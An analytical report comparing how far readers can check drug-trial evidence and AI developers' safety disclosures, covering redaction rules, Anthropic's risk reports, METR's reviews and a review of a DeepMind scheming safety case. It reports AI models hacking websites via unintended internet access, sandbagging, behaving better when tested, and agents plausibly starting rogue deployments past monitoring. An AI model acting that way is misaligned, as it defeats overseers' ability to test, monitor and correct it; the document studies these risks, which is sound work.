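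A meta-analysis can be reproducible and still rely on unreliable trials. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) examined 4,095 meta-analyses that included trials that journals later retracted. The researchers could recalculate 95.3% of them exactly. When they removed the retracted trials, the direction of the effect changed in about 8% of these recalculated meta-analyses, and statistical significance changed in 16%.

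Recalculation fails to reproduce a study's results more often when researchers have more freedom over which records to use. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* (2025) repeated 11 studies of joint replacements that drew on a large registry of operations, and seven reached different conclusions the second time. These studies were observational, whereas a trial's protocol fixes the patients and outcomes in advance, which probably explains much of the difference in failure rates.

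The evidence on calculation errors is moderately reassuring. Naudet's and Siebert's teams sought data on 99 trials, could check 26, and overturned none of their conclusions. Even if those 26 were a random sample, up to about 11% of trials could still have wrong conclusions. The sample was not random, and researchers or companies with something to hide were presumably less willing to share, although many who didn't share had ordinary reasons. Naudet's requests were ignored or refused for 15 trials. Seven of those requests got no reply, and two were refused for personal reasons such as sick leave.

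### Missing trials and missing harms

The strongest evidence concerns trials and side effects that journals never reported. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and colleagues (2008) used the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants to compile a nearly complete list of trials, since companies had to register their trials with the FDA before running them. The team then searched the medical literature for each trial.

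| The FDA's judgement of the result | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals had published 51 antidepressant trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. The published trials also exaggerated the average benefit by 32%. The drugs still beat placebo when Turner's team included every trial. Ioannidis (2008) was more critical in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, calling the drugs' effectiveness a possible "evidence myth" built from a thousand trials.

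Turner's team needed only a complete list of trials and the regulator's account of each result, not individual participant data. Because the list was complete and the team did not select trials for looking suspicious, the finding is much more general than a single case such as Study 329, at least for antidepressants.

Companies can also hide a trial's result by publishing the trial only in an article that combines it with others. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* (2018) found 23 antidepressant trials published only this way. The articles gave separate results on the main question, whether the drug beat placebo, for only five of them. Of the 107 pooled articles in the study, 88 had a positive slant.

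Le Noury and colleagues cite an examination of harms in 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs. Summaries of the trials recorded 151 deaths, but journal articles left out 94 of them. The articles also left out 8 of the 15 suicides. The drugs did not necessarily cause these deaths, but readers who don't know about them can't consider whether they did.

Adding missing trials does not always change a meta-analysis's results. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* (2022) added 29 trials to 20 meta-analyses that had overlooked them, and on average the results did not change. The added trials typically made up only about 10% of the weight in a meta-analysis. Eleven of them had already appeared in journals, but the original reviewers had missed them. Accidental omissions like these should distort results less than a company's decision to leave out its failures.

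The esketamine trials that Siebert and colleagues checked show a milder problem that publication alone does not solve. In one trial, the protocol allowed the company to test the lower dose only if the higher dose had a significant effect. It did not, but the article presented a result for the lower dose. All the numbers were correct, and a reader could find the problem by comparing the article with the protocol.

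### Does the chance of being checked deter misreporting?

Deterring companies from writing misleading articles could be the largest benefit of releasing evidence, but it is the hardest to measure because researchers cannot observe the articles that companies decided not to write.

The best hint comes from *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), which examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the trials were negative, and journals reported 47% of those accurately, compared with 11% of the negative trials of older drugs (by a slightly different count from the one in 2008). The exaggeration of the benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standardised scale.

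Independent re-analysis probably explains little of the improvement. The FDA had approved all four drugs by the autumn of 2013, when company portals were only just opening. By then journals had begun requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, American law required companies to post many results online, and New York had sued GSK over Study 329. Any of these, or the embarrassment that Turner's first article caused, could explain the improvement. The comparison also covers only four drugs of one type.

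Deterrence would also require a realistic chance that someone can get the data. In 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors proposed to make sharing compulsory, but the next year it settled for requiring each article to state whether the authors would share their data. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, studied 487 trials published in three leading journals after that rule took effect. Researchers declared that they would share data from 334 of the trials, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website. Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, compared 65 surgical trials from before the rule with 65 from after it, and found no link between the rule and actual sharing.

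Naudet's survey team got usable data for only 46% of the trials, even though the two journals had made sharing a condition of publication. The team had expected to get data for more than 80% if the policy worked. Half of the researchers who shared data did so within four days, so preparing the files was not always a great burden. Researchers who ignored the requirement had usually already published their article, so the journals had little left to withhold from them.

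## What do AI developers publish about safety, and how much of it can a reader check?

AI developers now publish hundreds of pages about the safety of their models, some required by law and some voluntary. Readers can follow the reasoning in these documents, look for gaps and compare it with the developer's earlier publications. They can rarely recalculate a result, because developers keep most of the underlying records private. Developers also choose what to redact, and neither California nor the European Union requires them to get a regulator's approval before redacting.

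### California's rule on redaction

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards and protect their models from theft. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

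Section 22757.12(f) of the statute, which AGORA reproduces, lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of any redaction and justify it in the published version, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The invented company from the start of this report could cite public safety to withhold its 150 harmful requests, and cybersecurity to withhold the wording that got one tester past a filter. Its training methods would probably count as trade secrets. Withholding its staged test scenarios would be harder to justify, because the statute doesn't list spoiling a test as a reason to withhold information. The company would have to argue that a spoiled test endangers the public, or that the scenarios are trade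 secrets.

A developer has to describe and justify a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is reasonable because a precise description of a security hole could reveal it, but it also means that readers may get the vaguest explanations for the most important redactions.

The statute doesn't assign any official to compare the two versions. The developer decides what to redact and keeps the full text. California's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and could then use the full text to check whether a redaction was necessary. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a problem, and the public version may not provide one.

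Two features of how the law is written probably matter more than the lack of a reviewer. First, the transparency report only has to summarize the risk assessments, so a company can leave out a bad result without making a redaction that it would have to mark or justify. Second, the rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with that section of the law. Anthropic describes its risk reports as part of a voluntary policy and says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond that policy, so the rule may not apply to its longest and most informative publications.

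SB 53 offers some protection against misleading omissions. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Californians can't obtain those summaries under the state's public records law.

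### The European Union and New York

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Before releasing a model, a signatory normally gives the Commission's AI Office a full report on its risks and safeguards, redacted only where national security law requires it. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine companies that breach their duties under the Act.

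Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only so far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require them to mark each removal, so a reader may not know that anything is missing. The AI Office could compare the summary with the full report, but the Code doesn't require it to approve the summary.

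The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the access law that Gøtzsche and Jørgensen used to get reports on slimming pills also applies to documents the Office holds. A request for a model report would face the law's exception for public security as well as the one for commercial interests.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's statute closely. Developers do not have to comply with it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

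These laws mostly grew out of company practice. Several developers had already written voluntary safety frameworks, which became a foundation for the California, New York and European rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table compares the two sets of rules in force with Anthropic's policy, which goes further than either in some respects.

| | SB 53 | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
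|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the full text | The developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office | The board, an oversight trust, at least 200 employees and sometimes an outside reviewer |
| Who chooses the redactions | The developer | The developer | Anthropic |
| What readers learn about a redaction | Its character and justification, where safe to give | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | That it exists and, usually, a brief reason |
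| Who reviews the choice | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An outside reviewer, in some cases |

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest on the company's website in early December. It commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its publicly released models and the riskiest models it uses only internally.

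Under the policy, Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum. The policy lists four reasons for making them: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Unlike California's list, Anthropic's is explicitly open-ended. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. The company also aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

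An outside review is required only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Skill with biological weapons doesn't count, so if none of its models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic could redact most of a chapter on biological weapons without triggering a review.

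A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, and readers of the public version therefore "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with its conclusions. This is somewhat narrower than the idea of a material redaction, which can hide something important and still leave readers enough to form a view.

Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a report counts as significantly redacted. That declaration can come from the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Employees who have seen the full text can object if they think the public version hides too much. Until July, the policy was to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic now promises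 to share it with at least 200 people, because some of the material is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate widely.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report, regardless of its redactions. Anthropic must then arrange the review, which can be private.

In a full review, the reviewer receives a version with only legally necessary redactions and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic asks the reviewer whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any of them bear on a disagreement with the report. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. For these reports, the policy offers a published opinion on the redactions from someone who has read a less redacted version, which European readers of redacted drug trials do not get.

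Two statements by Anthropic in November 2026 made it less clear when the duty applies. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the research threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's statement concerns a single model and the investor statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

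But the policy defines "highly capable" model by model. If Anthropic reads the definition narrowly, a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2 would still not need a review. On a broader reading, the company crossed the threshold in November, and its next report, due by mid-February 2027, needs a review if it is significantly redacted.

### What Anthropic withheld in August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. It rates the risk from Anthropic's models as low in each of four categories: misaligned models acting on their own, automated AI research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel chemical or biological weapons.

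Anthropic monitors its AI agents inside the company. The public version of its risk report acknowledges weaknesses in this monitoring but leaves the specifics to the full version, to keep them out of search engines and training data, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Besides keeping the details from human attackers, as an ordinary security redaction does, this keeps them from future AI models, which might otherwise learn from public text how to avoid being monitored.

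Anthropic also redacted caveats about how it protects its models from theft. The report lists ten security controls, and rud.is notes that caveats on six of them are missing, with no indication of which six. A careful reader therefore has to doubt all ten, including the four with no hidden caveat.

The third known omission, probably the most important, is an incident that Anthropic redacted completely. Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and told it to look for anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted unnecessarily. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model rated the missing incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and concluded that Anthropic could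 have published a more abstract account and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

An AI model reviewing its own developer's safety claims is a poor substitute for an independent person, a limitation acknowledged in the review. Still, this criticism went against Anthropic's interest, and the company published it with two others and called them fair. If the model's judgement was right, the redaction removed important information, and a less detailed account of it would have given readers much of what they needed.

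Earlier reports had similar gaps. The contents list of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) labels one appendix only "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell from the list what subject it covers. In a separate report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it had removed text that would make misuse easier, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". For the second reason, Anthropic itself weighed its commercial interests against the public benefit.

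The Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report when it came out. METR later used confidential material to review two sections of the report, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

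OpenAI's main safety publications are its system cards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each type of severe risk it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. For more dangerous models, it also commits to publishing information about safeguards. OpenAI can summarise or redact these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property. An internal advisory group receives fuller reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, which OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing in the framework.

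Google DeepMind publishes model cards and a Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, it published a separate report assessing the model against the framework.

Both companies mostly summarise, where Anthropic publishes a long document with marked gaps, so their readers know less about what is missing.

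Before SB 53, developers could also publish late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The law now sets a publication deadline for the models it covers but requires little detail.

### What readers can test for themselves

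With only the public text, a reader can still do a good deal of checking. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worked through the August report claim by claim. In its chapter on misaligned models, Anthropic divides the danger into several types of misalignment and treats the risk from each as a product:

*risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

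The formula is sound, and thezvi accepts it as an accounting identity. But the report's main claims describe the three factors in words such as "unlikely", "low" and "likely to be mitigated", so they don't give a reader figures to multiply and change, as the invented company's argument did.

Anthropic's final rating doesn't follow from the formula either. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic was cautious in raising the rating and candid about why, but a reader who checked every step of the argument would reach a different rating from the published one.

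Readers can test the logic of a safety argument without any data. Anthropic claims that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from a widespread misalignment that the company has failed to detect. thezvi objects that if a problem that large had escaped detection, the safeguards would probably have missed it too. Another objection is that Anthropic chose the report's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and then prepared for them, so its success against those eight is weak evidence about a ninth that nobody thought of.

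Readers can also compare a claim with facts published elsewhere. Part of Anthropic's case is that its monitoring would probably catch a model behaving badly. But thezvi points out that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. This gives readers good reason to be less confident in the claim, though it doesn't refute it.

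Readers cannot check some claims by any method. Anthropic argues that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, widespread misalignment. It also relies on its experience of deliberately training models to misbehave. thezvi found these two claims especially hard to evaluate as an outsider. To judge the first, a reader would need to know how Anthropic trains its models, which the company keeps secret.

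### A gap that no reader could have found

The August report also disclosed a safeguard failure, with enough figures for a reader to check part of the account. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

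Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' messages. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from exercises in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read a random 30 of those 378 and all 62 of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

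A reader can redo the subtraction and see that people read 92 of the 440. The number of dangerous conversations the search missed is more important, because even a tiny miss rate could matter among 133 million exchanges. Only someone with access to the transcripts could estimate that number, either by reading a random sample of those the model did not flag or by planting some known harmful ones and counting how many it found.

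The failure had already distorted Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from known biological weapons as "very low". The company now thinks the rating should have been "low". The report had not considered the contractor platforms, so even a reader with the unredacted text would have found nothing about them. Clinical study reports have a fixed format, which makes some missing sections easy to spot. But a risk report covers whatever risks its authors think of, and outsiders have no complete list of a company's systems to compare it with.

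### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The most thorough test of public text alone is Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They examined a safety case that Google DeepMind researchers, led by Mary Phuong, had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

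1. To cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as whether somebody is monitoring it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests of both.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm in this way. An outsider can challenge the first premise by finding a way to cause such harm that takes less skill, or the second by questioning the tests.

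Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work. They had almost no contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. They then examined the case's scope, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and looked for reasons to doubt each step. Finally, they wrote three opposing arguments. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to offset the bias of people who write a case for their own product.

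They challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth, and a misaligned model might not need it either.

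The safety case did not define "severe harm", so how much this proves depends on the definition used. Barrett and colleagues chose a definition that includes losses above $1 billion. CrowdStrike's failure meets it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's does not. In another paper, Google DeepMind described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and neither accident was nearly that severe. The premise looks weak under Barrett and colleagues' definition and more plausible under Google DeepMind's.

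The evidence cited for the first premise was easier to check. To support the claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, Google DeepMind cited evidence it labelled "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, which instead contained a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. Anyone with the published text can check that finding.

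For the second premise, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely a model without the ability would be to produce the poor test results than a model with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time and a model with it fails 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely without the ability, which is strong evidence that the model lacks it. But a capable model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the tests might measure the wrong thing. If a capable model would fail 60% of the time for these reasons, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would end up only 61% sure that the model lacked the ability.

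The reviewers did not publish ratios because the inputs would have been too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks these abilities in real use.

Their opposing arguments also included two broader criticisms. The first is that human overseers may not catch an AI model as they would an employee, because the model can work faster and produce more than people can realistically review. The second is that tests of a finished product are never enough on their own in fields such as aviation or nuclear power, where regulators also examine how the company built it. Feakins and colleagues make a similar argument for AI.

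Many of the reviewers' questions had no answer in the published text.

| What the reviewers could not settle | What would have answered it |
|---|---|
| Did Google DeepMind use the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, or was it only research? | A statement of its purpose |
| Did it cover the model alone, or also its tools, memory and surrounding software? | A description of the system |
| Could a small team use the model internally, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees? | Deployment and oversight plans |
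| Had the company looked for other ways the model could cause severe harm? | Its hazard analysis, if it had one |
| Could the model have failed the tests on purpose? | Evidence about sandbagging |

The reviewers judged Google DeepMind's safety case by the standards for a real deployment decision, which would be harsh if the company meant it as exploratory research. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, so complaints that the case departs from the expected format should carry less weight than the gaps in its evidence. The reviewers showed that the published argument did not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, but they did not show that the model was dangerous.

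Google DeepMind did more than most developers to help outsiders check its safety argument. It set out the argument step by step, listed some of the objections to it, and released the tests so other researchers can run them. Releasing the tests could make them less useful for evaluating later models.

For several of the gaps, Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had never done the work or had not published it. They spent much of their time producing substitutes for the missing material, such as their own analysis of how the model could cause harm. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

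## What can outside reviewers with confidential access establish?

An outside reviewer with confidential access can compare a developer's public safety argument with the full version and examine some of the evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published seven reviews and assessments of this kind between October 2025 and November 2026. In several, it agreed with the developer that the risk was low but found weaknesses in the argument. In the most detailed, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

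### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic argued in its pilot report that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

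METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It saw sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions the argument seemed to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

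Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four criteria:

- scope, or what kind of information the company had removed and how much
- justification, or whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons
- balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- materiality, or whether any redaction bore on one of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

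METR was satisfied with the scope, justification and balance of the redactions. Only two mattered to its assessment, and they concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the changes in Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that an outsider found it persuasive, but they don't know what it was.

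The materiality criterion is too narrow as worded. It covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement, but these two items had helped persuade METR to agree with Anthropic. METR reported them anyway. Hidden evidence that persuaded the reviewer is at least as important for readers to know about as hidden evidence that didn't.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad goals would probably reveal them there during complex work. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on such goals almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence, though METR considered it unlikely.

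Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original ones. The public got a better report but could not see how good Anthropic's argument was before METR corrected it.

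METR could question what Anthropic gave it, but it mostly had no independent way to check whether the documents and interviews were complete. It acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a company trying to game the review.

### Two more reviews of Anthropic's arguments

In March, METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again after reading the unredacted text. It also used its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from unreleased tests. This time, METR published two reviews, one of the report as it first arrived on 11 February and one of a revised draft from 3 March. It recommended that people read the first review, which shows what Anthropic had produced without METR's help.

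METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that the model might have detected it was being tested and behaved better than usual. Anthropic's tests had also missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected the tests had missed other things.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have included that evidence in a safety argument written beforehand. A reviewer who saw the same confidential material before release might therefore have been more worried.

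The May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey in which staff described how they used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated estimates in such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

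METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before then, which could also be dangerous. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

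Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in this report. But the argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey responses the company had only summarised or not published at all. METR had seen some of this material through other projects but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. The four criteria are of little use here, because they apply to passages a company has removed from a report, not to evidence it never included.

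### Four companies and a silent exit

All three reviews started from a document Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR chose the question itself and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

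Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also gave METR private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

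METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. Its evidence included a test in which one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents. METR also lists among its publications a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and published in October. The testers found new weaknesses in both cases. Someone who only reads a company's documents would be much less likely to find them, because the documents describe how the company believes its monitoring works.

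METR disclosed that any company in the pilot behind its four-company report could leave without METR telling the public, until that company approved the release of its private information. The published report names four participants, but a reader can't know whether a fifth saw its draft results and left. Erick Turner's team could find the missing antidepressant trials because companies had to register them with the US Food and Drug Administration, but METR's pilot had no public register of the companies that had joined.

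The companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says some interesting supporting detail was removed without notice to readers. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes several of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers would learn little from the report about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

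The terms have varied a good deal since then. The table covers the engagements for which METR has described the companies' rights most clearly.

| METR's publication | What the company could do | What METR tells readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Withhold its private facts or leave silently, but not block the report | Only redactions highly relevant to the conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
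| Two publications on AI research at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had redaction rights, and a description of every important redaction |

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes, and none altered a conclusion. Anthropic did not use its veto, but if it had, nobody outside would have known what METR thought, so the published reviews could be a favourable selection of those METR wrote. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

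### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved by far the most access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

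METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research before fully automating it, a question Anthropic had neglected in February. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, such as those a computer can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

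Readers can examine only part of the case for the doubling. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR changed its assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

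A rate of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed, while 2.9 would be a near tripling. METR also got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. To explain the lower figure, it suggested that Anthropic might have understated its models' earlier scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. With the public numbers alone, a cautious reader could accept that progress had probably accelerated without being sure that it had doubled.

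METR's confidence in the doubling therefore rests partly on material that the public can't see. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The comparison below shows how the redactions affected METR's main findings, and also draws on responses by Ajeya Cotra and Zvi Mowshowitz that appear later.

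| METR's finding | What readers can examine | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has about doubled | The benchmark index and METR's alternative estimates | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Some staff comments and an informal poll | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck is holding progress back | The conclusion | Details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts |

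The redactions most weakened the finding about AI's role. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but other explanations remained. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR itself thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. METR's guess of 80% applies to October 2026, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. An outsider would need the evidence Anthropic removed to choose between these explanations.

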